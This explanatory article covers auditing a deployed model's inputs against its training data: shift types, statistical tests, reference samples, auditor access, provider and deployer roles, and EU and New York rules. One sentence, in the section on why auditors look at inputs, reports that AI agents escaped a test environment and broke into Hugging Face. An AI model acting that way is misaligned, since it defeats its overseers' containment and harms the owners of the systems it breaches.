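# Checking a deployed model's inputs against its training data

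## What an input audit checks

A machine learning model learns from past records, and its measured accuracy holds only for new records that resemble them. An input audit checks whether the records a deployed model receives still resemble its training data. The auditor, meaning anyone who must judge the system or answer for it, examines the input data without first judging the model's answers, often before anyone knows which answers were right.

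A model trained at one hospital is often used at another. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and then tested on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients.

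That comparison needed a diagnosis for every X-ray. Even without diagnoses, staff at the NIH could have had a warning on the first day from their patients' ages, which averaged 46.9 years, compared with 63.2 at Mount Sinai. The images would also have shown a difference. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The staff could not have learned from the inputs that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of theirs, or that the model would rank their patients less well.

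Outcomes are sometimes not available in time to check a model's predictions against them. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor, which did not use outcomes, flagged differences between academic and community hospitals and changes in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests. It did not flag an upgrade at two other hospitals to the test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

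### The records being compared

The training sample is the set of records developers used to fit the model. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues used 70% of the patients for training and kept 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. An audit usually compares new data with a reference sample, a set of records that represents the training data. The reference sample is often a held-out part of the same collection. For example, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues drew 2,000 chest X-rays from a validation set and compared batches of 100 to 1,000 new ones with them. The new records, called deployment inputs, are whatever the model receives in use, usually without correct answers attached.

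The simplest check on a deployment input is whether it is possible at all, which data managers call conformance. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors*, a study of juvenile-justice records, gives the example of a zip code field, which should hold numbers and not text. Such rules need no statistics, but a record can satisfy all of them and still be nothing like the training data. For example, an 80-year-old patient's record can be valid even though the model was fitted on children.

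An audit also checks whether a record is typical of the training data. The training distribution describes how often each combination of values turns up, and an input it would almost never produce is out-of-distribution. Records that are not out-of-distribution can also cause problems. *Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) looks for these by predicting a plausible interval for each value in a record. It labels a record inconsistent when values fall outside their intervals, and uncertain when the intervals are wide.

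These record-level checks assess one input at a time. A batch-level check assesses a set of inputs together and can find things that inspecting single records would miss. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, a study of appendicitis in children, compares the same inputs for 430 patients in Regensburg and 301 in Düsseldorf. The appendix was visible on ultrasound in 64.5% of the Regensburg children and 24.3% of the Düsseldorf ones. It isn't odd for any one child's appendix not to show up on a scan, so the difference is apparent only when the proportions are compared.

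A batch of inputs may pass a test despite containing a handful of real anomalies, because they are too few to change the overall result, according to *Distribution Shift* in the documentation for DataEval, a software library for testing datasets. A failed batch test also does not show that any particular record is anomalous. In *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of batch tests, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) say that their framework cannot decide whether a given sample is in or out of distribution; with only one new record, the problem becomes anomaly detection. An auditor who wants to stop individual bad inputs and also notice a changed population needs to check both individual records and batches.

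### Other audits, and the word "data-centric"

An input audit checks whether new data match the training data. It doesn't assess the quality of the training data, so if the training sample is full of errors, deployment inputs with the same errors will pass. Several other activities have similar names. For example, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "data audits" to mean searching training data for problematic content, such as copyrighted text or hateful speech. Auditors can do that before the model has any users.

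Membership inference tests whether a developer used a particular record in training, while an input audit checks whether an input resembles the training data. Most deployment inputs were never in the training sample, and an input audit does not flag them for that. *RepoMark* (2025), which concerns code repositories, describes membership inference as a passive way to audit data usage. In practice, membership tests have trouble distinguishing records that were in the sample from those that only resemble it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports that standard tests confuse an exact record with its near-copies.

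An output audit examines what the model predicts or does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, where the auditor sends queries and reads the replies, is a good basis for audits of AI systems. That access is nearly useless for an input audit, because the auditor needs the reference sample and the deployment inputs, not the model. The two kinds of audit can overlap, though. The Toronto monitor compared patients' records across hospitals by running them through a trained classifier and comparing its outputs.

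In *Data-SUITE*, Seedat and colleagues use "data-centric" to describe tools that are applied to the data used to train and evaluate models and are independent of the predictive model. These tools may well use algorithms of their own to study the data. In one of the paper's motivating examples, "Bob" takes a trained model to another site and wants to know for which records he should not trust it. Because the check does not use Bob's model, its result applies to any model fitted on the same sample, but it cannot show whether Bob's model uses the value that looks wrong.

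Other writers use "data-centric" more widely. *Data-Centric AI* (2023) applies it to all systematic techniques for developing, iterating and maintaining data. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022), which shares two authors with *Data-SUITE*, extends it to training, testing and monitoring. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) uses it to mean turning governance requirements into things that an algorithm can measure. "Data-centric auditing" is not a standard name for input audits, and the methods that fall under it come from separate work in data management, statistics, chemistry, clinical monitoring and learning theory.

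### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces deployment data. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer, or label. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

where P(Y | X) is the distribution of answers for a given input. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define the usual types by which piece moves. In covariate shift P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays put, as when the patients get older but age means what it always did. In label shift P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays put: flu season brings more flu, and each case looks the same as before. In concept shift P(Y | X) changes, so that the correct answer for the same input is different, perhaps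 because of a new medical guideline.

In an invented example, a model estimates the chance that a patient is ill from one input, a blood test that comes back high or normal. Half of the 1,000 patients in the training sample had a high result. Of these, 40% were ill, compared with 10% of those with a normal result, and the model learned these two rates exactly. In the same sample, 80% of ill patients and 40% of well ones had a high result.

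| Per 1,000 patients | High results | Ill, among high | Ill, among normal | Ill in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 500 | 40% | 10% | 250 |
| Covariate shift | 800 | 40% | 10% | 340 |
| Label shift | 600 | 67% | 25% | 500 |
| Concept shift | 500 | 20% | 30% | 250 |

An input audit checks only the column of high results. It easily detects the covariate shift, since high results rise from 500 to 800, but the model's estimates are still exactly right for every patient.

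Under label shift, the number of ill patients doubles to 500, but the number of high results rises only from 500 to 600. The share of high results is 0.8 times the proportion ill plus 0.4 times the proportion well, so it rises by 0.4 percentage points for each extra percentage point of illness. The auditor cannot tell from the inputs whether the rise came from this label shift, with 500 patients ill, or from a covariate shift, with 280 ill.

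Real images hold more information than one blood test, but input checks on them have the same weakness. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of diseased patients in their test batches, comparing the model's outputs detected the change much better than comparing features of the images. For changes of scanner, comparing features worked better. On batches of 250 mammography exams, the output comparison caught 25% of scanner shifts, while the feature comparisons caught at least 80%, except for one that used a network with random weights. Their method can also distinguish the two kinds of shift without labels, but it estimates the new disease rate from the deployed model's own predictions, so it is not purely an input check.

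The concept shift in the last row might come from a new strain of the illness that seldom raises the blood marker. The model now gives the higher risk to the group with less illness. The inputs have the same distribution as before, so no input check can detect the shift, however many records it gets. Dolin and colleagues therefore use labels as well as inputs in their test for concept shift. They define concept shift with the input distribution held fixed, but *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) observes that in practice the inputs may change too. An input audit might then raise an alarm, but it would be detecting the change in the inputs, not the change in how they relate to the illness.

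So the size of the alarm is a poor guide to how much the model's performance has dropped. An auditor ultimately cares about harmful shift, which is shift that lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance. Dolin and colleagues treat this as a separate hypothesis with its own test.

### Reading a test result

Two batches of patients will never match exactly, even when there is no shift. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did. For inputs, Rabanser and colleagues write this as p(x) = q(x′), where p is the distribution of the training data and q is the distribution of the new data.

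Suppose half the blood tests in the reference sample are high, and the sample is large enough for the auditor to treat that share as exact. A batch of 100 patients then arrives with 60 high results. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from what the null hypothesis predicts, if that hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were true. Here it is the chance of 60 or more high results, or 40 or fewer, which is 5.7%. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so there is no alarm. If 600 of 1,000 results had been high, the p-value would have been below one in a billion.

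The cut-off, which the auditor should choose beforehand, limits the false-alarm rate, which is how often the check reports a difference when there is none. Power is how often it reports a real difference. With a batch of 100, the check detects the label shift in the table only about 46% of the time. A batch of 20 patients is enough to detect the covariate shift about 80% of the time. Under the concept shift, the check reports a difference exactly as often as it would with no shift, at any batch size.

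*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of p-values are widespread even among readers with advanced statistical training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a small p-value shows the data are unusual under all the test's assumptions together, but does not identify which assumption is false. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean there is a 1% chance that the data are unchanged. Many batch tests, for instance, assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling reference and new records together would not change their joint distribution. In the mammography data of Roschewitz and colleagues, each exam has four images, and they shuffled whole exams because shuffling single images can inflate the false-alarm rate.

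A large p-value is even easier to over-interpret. Dolin and colleagues' decision rule is to "accept" the null hypothesis whenever the test fails to reject it, and Greenland and colleagues object to this step. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues also tested the Mount Sinai model on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.756 there and 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and with a p-value of 0.273 they called the two comparable. But Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.674 to 0.838. The data were therefore compatible with no loss, but also with a bigger loss than the one at the NIH.

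## Why auditors look at inputs, and who answers for them

Input audits are useful when nobody can count a model's mistakes yet, or when someone counted them on people unlike those the model is used on. An auditor who always had the correct answers could count the mistakes directly and would have little reason to study the inputs.

In *DC-Check*, a checklist for people who build machine learning systems, Seedat and colleagues call tracking a model's performance the most basic form of monitoring, but note that in many real settings the labels, or correct answers, are delayed or unavailable. A company that buys houses, for example, can't compare a valuation with the resale price until the house sells, and if it keeps buying in the meantime, it repeats any mistake. In 2021 the property company Zillow lost an average of more than $80,000 on each home it bought on the basis of a valuation, according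 to *Data-Centric Governance*. Checking inputs may not have helped, though. If the same kinds of house became worth less, which is an example of concept shift, their descriptions would still have looked normal.

Predictions may also be confidential. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

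Confidentiality is a fairly weak reason to look at inputs instead of predictions. Inputs can include health records and incomes, which are often more sensitive than the predictions. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) point out in *P2NIA*, a proposal for privacy-preserving audits, that companies also keep the distribution of their data secret. The argument works only for someone who is allowed to see the inputs but not the predictions, such as a data manager who handles incoming records.

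### Audits of the wrong population

An audit of a model's outputs can correctly measure how the model treats a test sample and still give the wrong result for the people who actually apply. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone whose income is below a fixed line. An auditor tests it on a sample in which 5% of the women and 5% of the men are below the line, and finds the same rejection rate for both sexes. But among actual applicants, 15% of the women and 5% of the men are below the line, so the real gap is ten percentage points.

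Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove a general version. They measure the distance between two populations by total variation, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. They show that, for a distance α, two populations and a model exist for which the auditor's fairness estimate is wrong by α.

That is a constructed worst case, so they also tried real data. They took a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared how often it predicted a high income for men and for women. The true gap in California was 0.01. When they estimated the gap using people from other states, the average error was about 0.13. That is large, since by their account a common legal rule of thumb allows a gap of at most 0.2. An auditor who used people from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have reached the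 wrong verdict on the model.

These numbers are errors only because the question was about California. If the company started using the model in Utah, the Utah figure would replace the California figure as the right one. Somebody has to notice that the people have changed, and the change would show in the inputs.

Accuracy has the same problem. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to detect manipulated videos, scored entries on videos the company had made and then on videos from real users, who had not made them to fool the detectors. *Data-Centric Governance* gives the results for two entries. The entry that came first on Facebook's own videos, with about 83% accuracy, got about 57% on users' videos and came 905th. The entry that came fourth on Facebook's videos, with about 82%, got about 65% on users' videos and came first.

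### What a certificate assumes

A certificate issued before release has to assume something about data that don't exist yet, though this assumption usually goes unstated. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presents a catalogue for certifying machine learning applications, which the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz. It explicitly assumes that "all data distributions (training-, evaluation-, testing-, and new data) match" and that the distribution of new data will not change after release.

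They know this is a strong assumption. The same document lists mismatches between training data and the data a model receives in deployment among the unsolved problems of certification. Its example is driving systems that are trained on American or European roads and then used elsewhere. Partly for this reason, the catalogue covers only low-risk applications.

So the certificate means that the model will perform as tested if the new data are like the old. Winter and colleagues require a follow-up audit when developers change the model. But if the inputs change, that condition fails even though the model is the same. An input audit tests the condition directly. If it finds a difference, the test results no longer cover the new records, whether or not the model does worse on them. If it finds none, the condition has passed one test, though concept shift remains possible.

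There are good reasons to expect the condition to fail eventually. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, mention changing data, unplanned uses, and users who change their behaviour in response to the system's output. In the last case, the model helps make its own training data out of date.

### The case for querying the model first

The main objection is that audits shouldn't start with the data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor might have access to: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the learned numbers), and the trained model itself. They find uses for each. For example, examining the training procedure for Facebook's News Feed early on would have shown that one of its objectives gave "reactions" five times the weight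 of "likes", which ended up amplifying emotional content.

Cen and Alur object to relying on the training data because many different models can come from the same dataset. Two teams can start with identical records, choose different architectures or settings, and end up with models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Different models can also share a training procedure or skeleton. Only the trained model shows how the deployed system behaves, so Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box (query) access. This access lets auditors test situations that have not come up yet and use the same test on different models, without seeing trade secrets.

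An input audit shows only whether the records a deployed model receives resemble the ones it was trained on. It cannot show whether the model discriminates, or whether it works at all.

But an auditor who can query the Californian income model without knowing whose incomes it now predicts can't choose the right people to test it on. The two audits are therefore more useful together, because the auditor can use the inputs to decide which population to sample, then query the model to see how it treats that population. An auditor who can do only one should usually query the model. Still, Cen and Alur don't treat queries as always sufficient, and they include differences between training and test data among the reasons to examine a training set.

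### Who can get the data

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) want auditors to have much more than black-box access. They define white-box access as full access to the model, including its weights (the learned numbers) and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as training data, documentation and deployment details. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to evaluate the training data, so white-box access alone is not enough for an input audit.

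The people with access to a model's training data tend to be the least independent. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams can examine its training pipelines and datasets. Regulators have partial or full access and may review logs, while trusted outside auditors usually get partial access. External researchers, civil society groups and users can normally only try inputs and see the outputs. They may notice that a model works badly for them, but they cannot compare themselves with its training sample.

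When companies do share data, they often alter it first to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether offenders will reoffend and one predicting healthcare coverage. The auditor received either summary statistics alone, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Even for the simple task of comparing outcomes between groups, removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could greatly increase the error.

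An input audit may suffer more than a fairness audit, because anonymising records changes their distribution, and the distribution is what an input audit compares. One common method is randomised response, in which the company replaces some true values at random. In the general form that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use, a field with k possible values keeps its true value with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

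where ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. For a yes-or-no field with ε = 1, this comes to 73%. Suppose 10% of the patients in a training sample smoke. After the company adds the noise, about 32% of them appear to. A hospital where exactly 10% of patients smoke would then look very different from the training sample, although nothing has changed. An auditor who knows ε can correct the figure, at the cost of needing more records. One who doesn't know that the company added noise will report a shift.

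In P2NIA, a company can give the auditor synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the real ones, instead of letting the auditor query its model. The generator is designed to preserve the relationships between the protected attribute, the correct answer and the prediction, as well as those within twelve other pairs of variables chosen at random. This suits a fairness audit, but an input audit that used these records as its reference sample might raise an alarm over a relationship the generator wasn't designed to preserve.

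The newest evidence on access is less direct. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. For estimating unfairness, tested on 1,650 small classifiers, queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. That access was decisive, however, for catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. In some cases one resource could replace another, so an auditor who can't see a model's internals might ask for more data instead, though "data" in this study means queries to the model. None of the study's three tasks compares deployment inputs with a training sample, but the results suggest that access to internals is not always the most important thing to ask for.

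### Provider, deployer and auditor

Often one organisation builds a model and another uses it. The provider knows what the model was trained on and what it is for, while the deployer decides what goes into it. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray model knows when it has a new scanner but doesn't have the vendor's training images, which the vendor has without being able to see the scanner. Neither can compare the new scans with the training images on its own, so an outside auditor needs records from both.

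The provider has to document the model's intended use and its training data, including who is in each part of the data. One of the questions in *DC-Check* is whether the training data match the intended use. A bare list of sources is not enough, as an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic shows. Researchers who wanted to detect Covid-19 from chest scans used a well-known dataset as their group of patients without the disease, and many did not realise that those patients were children. According to Seedat and colleagues, the resulting model distinguished adults from children. A hospital that compared its adult patients with that training sample would find plenty of adults, all of them with Covid-19, and might see nothing wrong.

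The provider should also limit the intended use to what the data cover. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler imagine two companies that plan to sell a device in 30 countries but have data from only one. The first sells it in that country and collects the missing data through pilot programmes in the other 29. The second sells it in all 30 and has to recall it. The first company's decision gives an auditor a clear rule to check against, because any input from outside the one country is out of scope, whatever a statistical test finds.

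The deployer is responsible for knowing what data reaches the model and noticing when it changes, because it chooses the equipment and forms, and its staff decide whose records to enter. *DC-Check* includes three questions about deployment: whether anyone is monitoring the model, whether there is a plan for responding to a shift, and whether there are tools that show when to trust a prediction. Seedat and colleagues warn that monitoring requires choosing a time window, and that gradual changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. They add that an alarm covering tens or hundreds of variables may give people nothing to act on.

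Responding to an alarm usually takes both the provider and the deployer. *DC-Check* suggests retraining on the latest data if there is concept shift, and adding data for the groups that have become more common if there is covariate shift. The deployer can supply that data, but often only the provider can retrain the model. The deployer can stop using the model for the affected cases, or send them to a person, without the provider's help. If the contract doesn't say who acts after an alarm, the deployer knows about the shift but has no remedy.

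Inside an organisation, McGregor and Hostetler would separate the engineers who build the system from the people who verify it. The verifiers look for shifts after release and tell a third group, the data team, when new evaluation data are needed. If the same people do both the engineering and the verifying, the requirements tend to drift towards whatever the system can already do. An alarm threshold could easily drift too, since whoever would have to fix the model has a reason to set the threshold high.

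The paper illustrates the arrangement with two invented companies and a device that listens for a spoken "wake word". At one company, an automatic check alerts the verifiers by email that the incoming speech differs from the evaluation data. The verifiers find that the datasets contain too few accents, and the data team adds more. At a rival company, the first sign of trouble is a series of customer complaints. The paper does not measure whether separate teams catch more problems.

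Most of the speakers in Amazon's standard test for devices that respond to "Alexa" have a standard Nebraska accent, so a developer could pass the test without learning how the device handles other accents. Wake-word systems have performed worse for Black people. Comparing incoming speech with the test recordings could at least show that people with other accents were using the device.

### What an audit should leave on file

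If a model harms someone a year after an input audit, the audit file should show what the auditor compared and what anyone did about the result. Here is a possible record for the batch of 100 blood tests from the earlier invented example, with the other details also made up.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and reference sample | Model 2.1; held-out records from training data version 7, half with a high result |
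| Inputs checked | 100 patients, 1 to 7 June |
| Test and threshold | Two-sided test of the share of high results; alarm if the p-value is below 5% |
| Result | 60 high results; p-value 5.7%; no alarm |
| Power | Detects a true share of 60% about 46% of the time |
| Action | Clinic lead asked for a repeat with 1,000 patients |

The version numbers matter because a provider may retrain a model several times a year, and a new training sample can turn yesterday's unusual patient into an ordinary one. McGregor and Hostetler recommend a system that records which version of the training data produced which version of the model. Without it, the auditor may compare the inputs with data that the current model never saw. (Proving that the reference sample is authentic is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

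The auditor has to record the threshold before seeing the result. With a p-value of 5.7%, an auditor who picks the threshold afterwards can choose 5% and report no alarm, or 10% and report one. The record should also include the test's power, so that a reader can judge how strongly "no alarm" suggests that the inputs match the training data. It should include the checks that passed, too. At a 5% threshold, about one check in twenty raises an alarm even when the inputs do match, and someone who sees only the alarms can't tell whether there were more than chance would produce.

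Auditors probably won't find such records unless somebody has asked for them. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 software projects whose code or discussions addressed concerns such as privacy, fairness or explainability. Developers commonly logged how well their models performed, but usually not the fairness, privacy or explainability measures an auditor would want. The study did not look at input checks, and only 22 people answered its survey. Still, these projects already used special tools for responsible AI, and their developers did not log most of what those tools could measure.

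### Duties in law

A legal duty to monitor a system is different from a duty concerning its input data, because a provider can monitor accuracy, complaints and accidents without comparing any input with the training sample. For example, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires monitoring for unintended biases and outcomes, according to Cen and Alur's survey of audit laws. An input audit alone would not satisfy such a duty.

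The European Union's AI Act covers data and monitoring in separate provisions, which start to apply on different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed those dates in July 2026. The amended timetable, which appears in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the articles on data governance (Article 10), record-keeping (Article 12), information for deployers (Article 13) and the obligations of deployers (Article 26, whose fourth paragraph concerns input data). None of these duties is in force in December 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

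Article 72, on monitoring after release, is in another chapter and applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it seems to have little practical effect before December 2027.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared that month. The others were still in development, so a company that wants an official standard for its data has to wait.

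Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, extends this permission to deployers on the grounds that their actions can cause bias too. A deployer may need such data to check whether its applicants have the same ethnic mix as the training sample. The extension applies only in exceptional cases and does not oblige anyone to make the comparison. The law also simplifies documentation duties for small and mid-sized companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so an auditor may find less on file at a small provider.

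New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a law about outputs can still depend on inputs. Employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Under the city's rules, the auditor must use historical data from the tool's use by the employer or, in some circumstances, by others. The auditor may use other data, such as invented applicants, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur add that the auditor may leave out some of the historical data, such as particular periods, if the published summary discloses it. The rules thus ensure that the audit describes real applicants, but those applicants may be last year's. An employer that has since begun to recruit in another city, or for another kind of job, would need to compare the new applications with the audited ones to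 know whether the result still applies.

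## What the check assumes about the training sample

An input audit treats the reference sample as the standard, so faults in that sample can cause false alarms or let real problems go undetected.

### Getting the right records

The auditor needs a sample of the training data to compare with the model's inputs, but may not be able to get one. Hospitals restrict access to patient records, and developers of language models often don't disclose which web pages they used. An auditor can use a substitute, but any difference between it and the real training data then looks like a shift in the inputs.

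Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, met this problem while measuring how much can be learned from models about their training records. They needed images that resembled CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but that the model had never seen. The images they generated with an existing method looked realistic, but classifiers could tell them from real photographs with an AUC of about 0.915 to 0.975. Real substitutes can be just as easy to distinguish. Comparing emails from the company Enron, which are in the training data of some language models, with emails from a spam-research collection gave an AUC of about 0.98. Someone who holds the real records can run this test on any proposed substitute, and a good one should give an AUC near 0.5, which is chance level.

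The reference sample must also come from the version of the data that the current model was trained on. If the provider stored a cryptographic hash of the training file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), the auditor can hash the file they received and compare the two. Without a stored hash, the auditor can check whether the model makes fewer mistakes on the supposed training records than on new ones. Models usually do, so the auditor should investigate if there is no gap. A missing gap doesn't prove that the file is the wrong one, because a model that has learned only general patterns may not show a gap.

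Both sets of records must have gone through the same preprocessing. Software usually changes a record before the model receives it, for instance by converting units or filling in missing values. Suppose the training software replaced a missing blood pressure with the average, and the hospital's software replaces it with zero. The model then receives zeros that were not in its training data, and an auditor will miss them by comparing the raw records instead of the records as they enter the model. If the auditor processes only the reference sample, the check will report a shift that the auditor created. A simple test is to run the same twenty raw records through both versions of the software and compare the results field by field.

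### Exchangeable records

Many batch tests calculate their p-values by shuffling. The auditor mixes the reference records with the new ones, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures how much the groups differ. After thousands of splits, the p-value is the share in which the groups differed at least as much as the real samples do. This works only if the records are exchangeable, meaning that without a shift, every split would be as likely as the real one. Records drawn independently from a single distribution always meet this condition.

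Repeated records break the assumption. If the laboratory's system in the earlier example stores every result ten times, 60 high blood tests out of 100 become 600 out of 1,000. The p-value falls from 5.7% to below one in a billion, even though no patients were added. Repetition in real data is usually less obvious, as when a patient returns every week. The auditor can look for shared patient numbers, dates or devices, and then keep each patient's records together when shuffling, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with mammography exams.

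Records can also differ in ways that nobody intended. iWildCam is a collection of wildlife photographs from many cameras. One of its test sets uses the same camera locations as the training set, so the two nominally have the same distribution. Cebere and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two sets apart, and the best reached an AUC of 0.847. The sets differed, for instance, in their mix of labels and in how far the animals were from the camera. To correct their privacy audit for these differences, the researchers gave less weight to images whose origin was easy to guess. An image with an 80% chance of being from the training set counts as a quarter of an image. This left them with the equivalent of 14% of the sample.

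This result means that an input audit designed for a 5% false-alarm rate may raise alarms much more often. Suppose the auditor uses the training photographs as the reference sample, and the deployment inputs are exactly like the test photographs. With only 20 independent images from each set, an AUC of 0.847 has a p-value of about 0.0002 on a standard rank test, so the check would raise an alarm almost every time. These are not strictly false alarms, because the inputs do differ from the training photographs. But the inputs are still like the test photographs on which developers measured the model's accuracy.

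An auditor can find this out beforehand by running the check on the held-out test data as if they were deployment inputs. If the check raises an alarm, the auditor can use the test data as the reference sample instead, or look only for differences larger than the one between the training and test data. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence because, as Cebere and colleagues say of their own classifiers, someone else may build a better one that finds a difference.

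Rabanser and colleagues also found an unexpected difference in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits supposedly split at random into training and test data. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, and the training sixes were rotated slightly to the right. Comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below their threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (5% divided by the number of pixels, to allow for testing so many). They checked separately whether the difference harmed the model and found that it did not.

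Held-out data can also be too similar to the training data. iWildCam contains runs of nearly identical frames of the same animal. If developers split the images at random, one frame may end up in the training set and the next in the held-out set. A threshold based on those held-out frames would be too strict, and ordinary photographs of new animals would set off the alarm. Developers can avoid this by keeping each run in one set.

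### Why the reference sample should be held out

An image contains too many numbers to compare easily, so auditors often use a neural network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, known as a learned representation. They should train the network on one part of the data and run the test on another, because the network adapts to the images it learns from.

Suppose a network is on average 99% confident about the images it was trained on and 93% confident about new images of the same kind. An auditor who compares its confidence on the training images with its confidence on the deployment inputs will find a difference even without a shift, because the network was trained on only one of the sets. If the auditor uses held-out images as the reference sample instead, average confidence without a shift will be about 93% for both sets.

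In their MNIST experiments, Rabanser and colleagues fitted their networks on 50,000 training images, then compared 10,000 validation images with up to 10,000 test images. An auditor who has only the records the model was trained on can instead compute the representation with a network trained on other data.

The same problem affects a domain classifier, a model that learns to tell reference records from new ones. A flexible enough classifier can memorise where every record came from and get all of them right. Rabanser and colleagues therefore split both sets in half, trained the classifier on the first halves and tested it on the second. If there is no shift, it should do no better than chance on the second halves. Getting 60 out of 100 right would have a p-value of 5.7%, the same as the 60 high blood tests. Splitting the sets leaves only half the records for the test, and their domain classifier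 did badly when it had 100 new records or fewer.

### Enough records in every subgroup

A reference sample can be large overall and still too small for one group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new patients belong to a small group, and the share of high blood tests in that group rises from 50% to 80%. This adds only 6 high results to an expected 500, and the total typically varies by about 16 by chance. An auditor who looks only at the total will almost certainly miss the change.

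Testing the group separately helps if its normal rate is well known. If that rate is exactly 50%, then 16 high results out of 20 have a p-value of 1.2%. But if the reference sample has only 20 patients from the group, 10 of them with high results, the p-value is 9.6% (by Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both samples). The auditor should count the reference records in each group beforehand and calculate how small a change the test could detect. Counts are much smaller for combinations of groups. If 10% of 2,000 patients are over 80 and 10% of those have diabetes, only 20 patients are in both groups.

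Even a missing group can be hard to detect. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all of the images of one of the ten classes from the new data. Their best method detected the change in 7% of runs with 200 new images and in 70% with 10,000. If a reference sample of 2,000 people includes nobody from a group, that group may still make up as much as 0.15% of the sampled population, at 95% confidence.

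### A sound sample that fits the intended use

The most important assumption is that the training sample is good enough to serve as a standard. The check cannot test this, so a pass means only that the inputs resemble the training data, not that they are good.

Suppose developers build a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for all adults in a city where 20% of adults are Asian. They train it on 2,000 records from a few clinics that happen to have no Asian patients. The same clinics are the first to use the model. An auditor compares the next 500 patients with the training sample and finds the same mix of ages, weights and medicines. The share of Asian patients also matches, at 0% in both, so every test passes.

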